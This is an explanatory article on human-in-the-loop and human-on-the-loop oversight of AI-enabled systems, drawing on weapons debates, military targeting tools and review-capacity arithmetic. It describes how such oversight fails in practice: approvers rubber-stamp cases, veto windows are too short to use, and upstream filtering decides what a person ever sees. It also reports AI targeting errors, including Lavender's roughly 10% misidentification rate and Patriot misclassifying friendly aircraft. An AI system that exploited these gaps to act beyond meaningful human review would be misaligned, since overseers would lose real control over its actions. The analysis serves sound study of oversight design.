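# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of AI-enabled systems, and its limits

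## What human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of giving a person power over an AI-enabled system, which is any system where AI performs at least one function that affects a decision or action. Under human-in-the-loop control, the system cannot decide or act without a person's contribution, usually an approval. Under human-on-the-loop control, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop, change or override it. An armed drone that fires only on its operator's command has a human in the loop. A defensive gun that shoots at incoming rockets by itself, unless an operator vetoes the shot, has a human on the loop. Human-out-of-the-loop describes systems that no person approves or supervises while they act.

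### From control engineering to weapons

The loop in these names is a feedback loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator applies a correction, which affects the next measurement. A thermostat can do this without a person present. A driver who holds a steady speed by glancing at the speedometer and adjusting the pedal does the controller's job, and so is fairly literally inside the loop.

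Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NASA, divided control systems into closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop" and systems with one. Only systems that engineers understood thoroughly, and whose performance they could judge by simple criteria, ran without human feedback. In all others, a person supplied the judgement and adaptation. Pedelty described the history of automatic control as a cycle in which engineers build a working system with a human in the loop, work out how the human controls it, and design machinery to do the same. They can remove the human if the machinery is precise and reliable enough. Otherwise the human stays, but the work is less tedious. The autopilot of the time, for example, kept an aircraft stable in roll, pitch and heading, and left the pilot to navigate and to avoid storms and other aircraft.

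In this account, the human is in the loop because no machine can yet do the work, not as a safeguard. The engineer hopes to need the human less. But people who ask for a human in the loop today often mean that a person should stay even where a machine could do the job.

Meanwhile, research on the human operator was becoming a discipline. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides its growth between 1940 and 1985 into three fifteen-year phases, and says that in the middle one engineers modelled the entire closed loop with the operator inside it. Computers then changed what the operator did. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms at different degrees of automation. The idea of supervisory control came out of this work. Under supervisory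 control, a computer decides and acts on its own for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. With one experimental arm at MIT, the operator could record a string of commands for unscrewing a nut, start it running, and take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

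That is human-on-the-loop control, though it isn't called that. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of imprecise language about human involvement, suggests that Sheridan and colleagues' drawing of supervisory control may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. The drawing has a sensor-actuator circuit that runs without a human and a longer circuit that includes one.

Sheridan and Verplank also gave the field its scale of ten levels of automation. In paraphrase, it runs as follows.

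| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
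| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Levels 2 to 4 describe a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Shneiderman (2020), one of the scale's many critics, objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that it puts everything on a single line, so that more automation must always mean less human control. But a programmable thermostat, an example from the National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems*, is automation that gives a householder better control of the temperature. A refinement published in 2000 and co-authored by Sheridan split a system's work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), because a machine may do nearly all of one and none of another. Sheridan remarked that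 people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The scale is a poor measure of how much control a person has, but it remains useful for marking the line between levels 5 and 6, where approval turns into veto.

The most quoted definitions come from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input or interaction. The report quotes an earlier US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and monitor the execution of certain decisions.

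Human Rights Watch, whose definitions of these terms are the best known, campaigned against "fully autonomous" weapons. It included any human-on-the-loop weapon whose human supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. Later users of the definitions tend to omit this caveat that the label might not describe the actual level of human control.

Official documents have used these terms inconsistently. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons uses "semi-autonomous weapon system" for what *Losing Humanity* would call a human-in-the-loop weapon. The main exception in American policy concerns nuclear weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2024 White House framework that forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions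 on nuclear weapons. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also found members of Congress, generals, intelligence officials and technology companies using the phrase freely. A British discussion card for defence researchers, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, also lists humans over, beside and after the loop.

In machine learning, a "human in the loop" is often an annotator who repeatedly labels the training examples about which the model is most uncertain. These labels shape what the model learns, but the system does not wait for them before making a live decision. A company that employs thousands of annotators may therefore have nobody with power over what its system does once it is running. Simulator designers use the term differently again, calling a flight simulator "human-in-the-loop" simply because a trainee is flying it.

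### The gate and the switch

The words "in" and "on" describe a person's position but leave unclear what the person does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test. They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot generate its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override the output, or the process itself.

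An easy way to apply the test is to imagine that the person leaves the room. The person was in the loop if the system then halts and waits, and at most on the loop if it carries on. By this test, levels 5 and 6 of the old scale differ in kind, although they are only one step apart. Level 5 has an approval gate, where the system waits for approval, and level 6 has a veto window, during which a person can still stop the action.

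A compulsory signature is a gate, however routine it has become, because nothing takes effect without it. A supervisor who watches attentively and decides not to interfere has made no causal difference to that output, but the supervision still matters because he or she would have intervened if the output had been defective. When a supervisor does interfere, that one result depends on him or her, which is why the two roles can feel alike to the people doing them. They still differ because the gatekeeper has to act on every output, while the supervisor acts only when interfering.

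Software agents and cars supply everyday examples of both. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for a to-do list application, describes an approval gate. When an automated routine reaches a step such as a bulk deletion, it pauses, puts up a question like "Delete 12 completed tasks?" and does nothing more until the user answers. Adaptive cruise control is a common case of a human on the loop. It adjusts the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front without asking, while the driver monitors it and can step in. (DiNapoli points out that the same driver counts as in the loop if one includes the steering, so the answer depends on where one draws the loop.)

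One person can hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but chooses its own route around traffic unless someone objects. The occupant is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car also brakes too fast for anyone to intervene.

Baum and Laux also count it as human-on-the-loop control when a driver cannot stop the emergency braking but has set its sensitivity beforehand. They distinguish three modes by when the person can act.

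In the synchronous mode, a person follows the operation in real time, for example on a dashboard, and can intervene before an output takes effect. If an office holds a day's decisions until somebody has reviewed them, Baum and Laux still call the review synchronous, with a delay.

In the asynchronous mode, the person reads logs or audits results at intervals, after the decisions have taken effect. They can then change a setting or trigger retraining, which affects the system's later decisions but cannot change the outcome of past cases.

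In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits, permissions or thresholds before the system operates and does not watch each action. Every design choice constrains later behaviour, so Baum and Laux add conditions to avoid counting all design as supervision. The limits must apply to a live process in a particular setting, and the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revise counts as ordinary design. They think this mode may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for the other two.

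Still, calling this human-on-the-loop control stretches the term considerably. Unlike an operator ready to stop the system, someone who set a threshold months earlier cannot protect a particular person from a bad decision that is about to hurt them. Knowing that a system has a human on the loop is therefore of little use without knowing the mode of oversight.

The causal test also deliberately leaves out how well a person does the job, so somebody who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is fully in the loop. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. On their account, a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory person in it, so the definitions do not support the common habit of ranking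 "in" above "on".

### Why the models appeal

The rule "no strike without a person's approval" is easier to state than most other requirements on AI. A minister, a soldier and a voter can all understand it, and an inspector can check whether a system has an approval step without knowing how the software works.

When a particular officer, doctor or caseworker has to approve an action, there is also somebody to question afterwards. DiNapoli, who wants the US military to give up the loop vocabulary, concedes that finding a human place in or on the loop gives people some comfort that humans are accountable in the end. IBM's public guidance on AI safety likewise recommends human-in-the-loop methods as a way to ensure that an actual person answers for a system's actions. The person who approved the action may still not be the right one to blame.

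Human approval also gives a last chance to stop an error. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal quoted by DiNapoli, argued that the law of armed conflict creates an expectation that the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the final assessment. The same reasoning makes sense outside war, since a deletion or a payment may be impossible to undo and asking first takes little effort. Designers of coding agents seem to agree. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of written set-ups that let these agents work through many steps without a new prompt for each. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, touched a live system, involved money or reached outside the organisation.

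Organisations can also start with human-in-the-loop control and move to human-on-the-loop control later. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that human-in-the-loop is the present default, and many expected a move to human-on-the-loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and a gradual release as confidence grew. This repeats Pedelty's cycle from sixty years earlier, with trust replacing technical duplication as the condition for letting the human go. In one defence case, national law ruled out the move by requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do.

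In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend a human in the loop for discrete actions with long periods between decisions, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend a human on the loop where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval.

### Control as a correcting signal

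In a feedback system, control is a correcting signal that enters the circuit at a particular point. An engineer who wants a person in charge draws the person in or beside the controller's box on the system diagram. This works well for an aircraft or an undersea robotic arm. Institutions have applied the same diagram to hiring, sentencing and military targeting, where it suggests that controlling the whole system means putting someone where they can send a correction.

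The term "human-in-the-loop" has lost part of its original meaning. Pedelty's pilot corrected the aircraft continually and saw what each correction did. An official who approves a recommendation acts once per case and may never learn how it turned out, so there is hardly any feedback loop. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries to recover the older idea. It describes person and machine as sharing one cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and warns against reducing "human-in-the-loop" to a static checkpoint.

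The everyday meaning of "in the loop" causes further confusion. *Humanwashing* observes that a friend who keeps someone "in the loop" gives them information, which does not give them the power to change anything. Research on operators who perform badly when "out of the loop" has likewise focused mainly on what they know about the situation. An organisation can therefore describe a person who only receives reports as in the loop, using the phrase in a familiar sense, while its audience takes this to mean that the person has control.

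Once a loop model stands in for control over an institution's use of AI, it rests on six assumptions:

1. There is one bounded decision to control.
2. A person is placed at that decision.
3. That person has time to consider it.
4. That person can recognise a bad output.
5. The person's intervention takes effect.
6. Control over the system is the sum of such interventions.

Hobbs and Li say that a task suits human-in-the-loop control only if actions come slowly enough for both human and machine to know the state of things, and if the human has time to evaluate each recommendation. A policy that simply demands a human in the loop omits these conditions. DiNapoli similarly complains that the concept contains no qualitative threshold for human involvement.

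Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control have different results when the operator runs out of time. With a human in the loop, the system does not act without approval, which can itself be dangerous. *Losing Humanity* describes Iron Dome, an Israeli rocket defence system that recommends a response and requires the operator to decide almost at once whether to fire. If approval comes too late, the rocket lands, so the operator is under pressure to approve. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead unless the operator overrides it in time. According to the writer Peter W. Singer, whom the same report quotes, the operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, has half a second to do so.

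The two kinds of control also differ in how a person catches a bad output. A person in the loop is given each case to approve or reject. A person on the loop must first notice the bad output among many that are fine, and so needs to be good at watching as well as judging.

The fifth assumption, that the override has an effect, may seem obvious, but an override can be built into a system and still be unavailable in practice. Shneiderman gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control software could push against the pilots. Although a diagram of the cockpit would have shown a human on the loop, the manual did not describe the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override.

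The sixth assumption, that control is a sum of interventions, matters most when the loop models are applied to institutions instead of machines, and people rarely state it. It implies that an organisation can always gain control by adding another approval or supervisor, and that what people do before or around the decision does not count. Even older automation did not work that way. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes control there as layered, with engineers designing the logic offline and operators monitoring online. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, similarly distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) notes that current in- and on-the-loop approaches cover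 only the immediate interaction between individuals and systems, and proposes extending the loop to design, deployment and governance.

That proposal may stretch the word too far, and the anticipatory mode is already hard to fit. A person who sets limits in advance intervenes in no single output, so there is nothing to add to the sum, yet the limits may govern every output the system produces. Governments also worry about the converse case. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if he or she only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended.

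## Where the decision is made and who shapes the options

The loop models assume one bounded decision that a person can approve or stop. The causal test that separates "in the loop" from "on the loop" also assumes one. The test is whether a process could produce its output without the person, so applying it requires first defining where the process begins and ends.

### Drawing the boundary

The occupant of Baum and Laux's car must approve lane changes but cannot stop the emergency braking. If the boundary includes the whole journey, the occupant is in the loop again, because the car cannot set its own destination.

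In adaptive cruise control, the driver's label depends on whether the system boundary includes the steering, and DiNapoli adds that the technology keeps changing where that boundary falls. Mitsubishi's 1992 version only warned of objects ahead, while later versions brake and control the throttle. If a manufacturer adds automated steering and parking, crash investigators would have to choose which system to examine before they could say what the driver's role was.

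The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would essentially be calling plays for the uncrewed ones. DiNapoli asks whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop. A football coach calls plays but does not take part in them, which suggests that the pilot is at most on the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. An uncrewed aircraft might also leave its task to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot who sent it.

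By the causal test, the pilot is in the loop for the mission, which does not start without an order. The pilot is on the loop for any attack there is still time to call off, and out of the loop for any attack that happens too fast to stop. Three accurate reports on the same flight could therefore label the pilot's role in three different ways.

James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the system. If the loop is defined this broadly, even a fully autonomous weapon has a human in it, and a rule requiring one would not prohibit any system.

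### The case against the loop, and a reply

DiNapoli has four complaints about the loop as a way to govern military AI. In a complex system, it is hard to say which loop is relevant. The concept sets no minimum for what the person does, so even an inattentive operator counts as in the loop. It draws attention to the people who use a system and away from those who design and test it. It also describes people by their position relative to a machine, although in war the machine ought to be subordinate to them.

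A naval accident illustrates the complaint about neglected designers. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally, and the crew became confused when control passed to another station by accident. The failure was in a steering interface rather than an AI model, but being fully in the loop did not protect the sailors from choices that designers had already made.

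One reply to the complaint about vagueness is that a rule can name the decision it covers. The White House framework on nuclear weapons does this, covering both the president's order and the information behind it. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons also names its subject, which is whether an activated weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DiNapoli says "the loop" appears nowhere in department policy. The vagueness is therefore more a problem in speeches and press releases than in binding rules. A rule could also address the complaint about quality by requiring that the person who decides have a minimum of time and information.

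The complaint about upstream choices is harder to fix with better drafting. A rule about selecting and engaging targets can be clear and still not cover the software that finds and recommends them, because that software is not a weapon. DiNapoli's alternative, that a human should be able to understand and shape a system's outcomes, also has an unclear scope, because someone must decide which outcomes count.

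### From the sensor to the approval

US joint doctrine describes targeting as a six-step cycle, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. The commander's decision is the fourth step. A US Army exercise in 2020 shows how much AI can do before that.

Project Convergence 2020 was a live-fire demonstration in the Arizona desert, set in an imagined 2035. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement from start to finish. Satellites in low orbit photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. The station stood in for TITAN, a system the Army was developing to combine intelligence from many sources.

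**Data collection** determines what can become a candidate. A satellite image may show a rocket launcher but miss the people sheltering behind the next wall, and the approver will not learn of them unless somebody looks again. The data may also be deceptive. Suits (2020), in *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities*, quotes an Army science adviser who wanted the software to be smart enough to treat a tank that appeared to be on water as suspect.

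Detection determines how each object is labeled. Prometheus, an AI program whose accuracy was still improving, combined the data, identified targets and produced their coordinates. Operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm its findings, and they could open images and live feeds from their map display. In another scenario, a Gray Eagle drone processed its data on board and identified a threat without sending the raw data back to a command post. This is faster, but it leaves an approver with less to check the result against.

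The ranking of targets determines which one a commander considers first. In one demonstration, according to Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster*, software identified an enemy air-defence weapon, marked it as necessary to destroy and recommended a howitzer, all before a human became involved.

Before a system can rank options, someone must choose how to measure their importance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that militaries now use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. An officer may therefore approve each strike correctly and still serve the wrong objective.

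**Nomination** turns an object of interest into a proposal to strike it. Before the attack on Iran in 2026, the US military's Maven Smart System reportedly generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance (Anews, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026, relaying reporting by the *Washington Post*).

**Weapon pairing** determines much of a strike's effect, including the size of the blast and when it arrives. At Project Convergence, the FIRESTORM program compared the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It recommended a long-range cannon for a target 40 kilometres away. It also prevented two units from firing at the same target, which they otherwise needed a phone call to avoid.

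The number of options a system offers can be misleading. Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* that FIRESTORM found six firing solutions for a particular target in 2020 and 21 a year later. The added options were all ways to hit that target, so they gave the commander no additional targets to compare it with.

Operators then approved the recommended cannon, and it fired. Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters that the AI had located the targets and added, "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." This is human-in-the-loop control by any definition, because the cannon fired only after a person approved it. Meier concludes that none of the three systems selects or engages a target on its own, and that the commander still decides. That is correct about the final step, but the commander was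 choosing among targets that the software had found and matched to weapons.

The Army staged this exercise to show the technology at its best, so it reveals little about how often the software was wrong. It is useful as evidence of the order of events. A person could reopen an earlier stage, as the operators who sent the drone did, but only with deliberate effort.

### Gospel

The best-documented system in use is Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used since 2021. It looks for buildings, tunnels and other physical targets, while a separate tool, Lavender, identifies people as targets. Accounts of Gospel give the same order of steps in the targeting process but differ on how much humans do at each step.

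In an explanation updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Gospel as a research aid that combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests objects more likely to have a military use. An analyst independently examines the basis of each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve any resulting target. An operational commander then decides separately whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) relays reports that match part of this account, namely that the system shows the analyst the information behind each recommendation and that at least one other party reviews the result.

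RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* summarises media reports in which the analyst has a smaller role, only confirming the target before it goes to the commander. According to these reports, the output also includes a report on the likely number of civilian casualties, so the system would supply part of the basis for the commander's legal judgement as well as the target.

The IDF now says its tools cannot generate targets on their own, but in November 2023, in a post that DiNapoli quotes in translation, it described Gospel as enabling automated tools to "produce targets at a rapid pace". Outsiders cannot determine how thorough the analysts' work is, because the army does not publish the data or the records of what they rejected.

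Some of the dispute does not depend on those records. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. They offer this as reassurance, but a preliminary step can matter a great deal because it determines which buildings the analysts examine. DiNapoli cites press reports that the IDF often ran out of good targets in earlier conflicts, and with AI could assemble new ones faster than it attacked them. Even if every analyst was careful, the tool had changed the set of targets they could approve.

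### What approval cannot recover

A filter limits what the person reviewing its output can choose. Suppose a system scans 1,000 candidate objects, 20 of which are valid military targets, and shortlists ten, seven of them valid. A flawless approver would approve those seven and reject the other three.

The approver has prevented three wrongful strikes, so the approval gate was worth having. But the system left out 990 candidates, and 13 of them are valid targets. The approver cannot recover any of these, because approval can only remove candidates from the system's list of ten.

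Suppose an engineer then changes the ranking to favour targets that aircraft can reach within the hour, and ten different candidates appear. The same flawless approver, using the same judgement, now authorises a different set of strikes. Reviewers would find no error in either set of approvals, although the engineer's change had more effect on who was attacked than the approver did.

In war, the final approval before a strike can protect people in a building that was wrongly listed as a target. But approvers sometimes also need to compare targets, and they cannot add one that was left off the list. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose a shortlist of ten targets includes an ammunition store under a block of flats, while a store of equal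 military value in an empty field ranked eleventh. The approver might properly find the first one lawful and would never know about the second. Outside war, being left out can itself be the harm, as when a hiring system drops a good applicant before any recruiter sees the list.

Commanders have always depended on staff to sift options for them. A commander can ask a staff officer why a site is missing from the list, and may learn something from the answer. With software, the equivalent is to widen the list, change the criteria or inspect a sample of the rejected candidates. The 990 left off the list are still available to an approver who can do these things and has time. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who must supply ten priority targets and writes the instructions that an AI platform uses to find them. That analyst has real influence over the list, unlike an officer who receives only the finished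 ten.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that by the time an AI asks for approval of a strike, it is far too late. Algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that constrain the choice. Because requiring approval at every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, they propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

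Their model represents a system's behaviour as a spectrum. Slow-changing components stand for influences such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast-changing ones stand for reactions to local conditions. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the circumstances.

The article's diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy. It reports no test and gives no example of a commander's order being turned into a set of weights. One symbol means the system's actual behaviour in the text but the supervisory constraints in the figure. Somebody would also have to translate the commander's intent into weights, and that person's choices would shape the options as the engineer's did in the example, though perhaps more openly.

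### Judgement formed beside a system and through it

Human approval is most valuable as a check when it rests on something other than the system's output. Baum and Laux distinguish two ways of forming a judgement with a machine. In complementary judgement, a person works beside the system, as when a judge weighs a risk score against the law, the facts and an impression of the defendant. In hybrid judgement, the system is part of the person's own thinking, as when a surgeon uses a computer-generated overlay of hidden tissue to see boundaries that would otherwise be invisible.

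Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. If so, the system has only added information. If not, it has partly determined what the person perceives or how they reason. They accept that this is a matter of degree. It is also separate from whether the person is in or on the loop, since a system can shape the judgement of both a surgeon who must make every cut and a supervisor who rarely intervenes.

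Thinking through a machine can be very useful, as it is for the surgeon, but it becomes a problem when the same person has to catch the machine's mistakes. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the system's predictions have reshaped the doctor's idea of what a dangerous decline looks like. The doctor can still overrule an alert, but will tend to do so using ideas learned from the system, and so may miss the same things it does.

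This differs from accepting an output with too little checking, because it can happen even when the doctor checks every alert carefully. Two assessments that share a source can agree because both are wrong in the same way.

The IDF has said that its goal is a full match between Gospel's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A match is good evidence that the identification is correct if the analyst studied the site without seeing the recommendation. The evidence is weaker if the analyst started from the recommendation and its sources, because that starting point accounts for some of the agreement. The IDF's procedure is closer to the second case, since the analyst examines a suggestion in light of the sources that produced it and adds others where relevant. This can catch a misreading of those sources but is less suited to finding what they lack.

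In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that the way a system frames its recommendations may predispose people to accept them, even when people make the entire decision. Baum and Laux suggest designing systems to bring out disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark. An army could apply this by giving some analysts the raw material without the recommendation and comparing the results.

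### Suppliers

Some of the limits on what an approver sees come from outside the organisation. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe five ways in which a commercial supplier can shape military decisions without any command authority:

- It can build refusals and restrictions on use into the model or the contract.
- It can update the model, which may change its recommendations and its errors.
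- It can suspend access or raise the price, and the possibility alone gives it leverage.
- It can keep the workings hidden, so that operators cannot reconstruct why an output was missing.
- Its product can gradually become the standard by which staff judge what is normal or possible.

A person may therefore be in the loop while a supplier determines the available options. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, and they are promoting a version of their own design, whose internal mechanisms they keep secret. But none of the five requires bad intent, and updates and terms of use are ordinary features of commercial software.

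The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude, an AI model that had been integrated into Maven, shows some of this influence. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Anthropic demanded that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully automated strikes or to track US citizens. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred government agencies from further use of Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The military kept using it in the meantime. According to Anews, one person familiar with the matter said the government could invoke its powers to keep the technology if Anthropic tried to cut off access.

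So the supplier could set terms, but it could not simply impose them on a state. The disputed limit would also have kept people involved in strikes. A supplier's restriction can reduce a government's freedom of action while protecting human control over individual attacks. Wei and Shu's idea of "decision sovereignty" mainly concerns the government's freedom. However, a supplier's terms are not a stable safeguard. After employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew its Maven contract and ruled out work on weapons, but it later removed that restriction. By April 2026 it was among the companies that might replace Anthropic.

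Wei and Shu want the state to own the software layer that routes tasks, applies limits and keeps records, so that it can swap one supplier's model for another. This would let a ministry freeze a model's version and see which rule suppressed an output. It would not by itself give the officer who approves a strike more influence over the list, because the ministry would set the limits instead of the company.

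## How time and volume limit approval and veto

An approver who wants to widen a list of targets or look at the raw images needs time to do it. So does a supervisor who wants to stop an action. A veto works only if the person can do four things before the veto window closes:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < veto window

Approval works only if the reviewers have enough hours for the cases:

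number of cases × time each case needs ≤ reviewers' hours

Suppose a hypothetical office keeps five reviewers on duty around the clock, giving it 120 hours of review time a day. That allows 7.2 minutes per case at 1,000 cases a day, and 43 seconds at 10,000. If a proper review takes half an hour, the office can handle only 240 cases a day.

| Cases a day | Time per case with five on duty | Reviewers on duty needed for half an hour per case |
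|---|---|---|
| 240 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 21 |
| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 208 |

These averages are generous because they assume that nobody takes a break and that cases arrive evenly. If half of the 1,000 cases arrived within three hours, each of those would get 1.8 minutes.

A shortage of reviewers is easier to miss than a late veto, because reviewers can clear any queue of unreviewed cases by spending less time on each one. The records will still show that a person approved every case.

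*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls a shortage of time inherent if it comes from the situation and induced if it comes from the organisation. Its example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch. AI could detect a launch sooner and so give leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate detector can raise a rare false alarm, and the consequences would be so grave that people would have to check every alarm. Checking takes longer if nobody can see why the system raised the alarm, and it may use up all the time gained by faster detection.

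### Seconds to decide

C-RAM, the American anti-rocket gun, is the usual example of a veto window too short to use. Peter W. Singer puts the window at half a second, which is close to the limit of human reflexes. People need roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and longer if they must choose between responses. In half a second, an operator might manage to press the button but could hardly work out whether the object on the radar was a rocket or a helicopter.

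The half-second figure comes from a writer, not a published specification, and the real window must vary with the distance at which the radar detects the rocket. Even two or three seconds would leave the crew little time for judgement. The crew makes its useful decisions earlier, when it chooses the directions in which the gun may fire and the hours when it may fire automatically. The weak veto is tolerable partly because small, fast objects falling on a military base are almost always rockets or shells.

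Patriot, a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles, works in a more crowded sky. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft had also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself.

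The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than a C-RAM operator has. But their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not compare the classification with the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

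The automation's share of the blame is debatable. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended more operator involvement, but it also blamed failures of identification and of communication between units. In the F/A-18 case, according to the writer Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers into their ready state as a precaution, and the missiles then fired automatically. If so, the order had the effect of approving the launch, though the officer meant it only as preparation.

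Drivers have similarly limited time when a car that steers and brakes by itself prompts them to take over. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking their mirrors less. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

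The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for an unresponsive driver before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally stopping. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed that deadline. The delay is manageable because the car has a fairly safe fallback. An air-defence crew has none, since holding fire may let a missile land and firing may kill a friendly pilot.

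### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli tool that, according to press reports, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The main account is an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli magazine +972, quoted in Longreads (2024). According to the investigation, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why it had marked each person or to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported normally spending about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male.

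Confirming that a target is male can catch only one kind of error, because it doesn't show whether he is a fighter. Amoroso and colleagues cite the same investigation for an error rate of about 10%, with errors that included people who had only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

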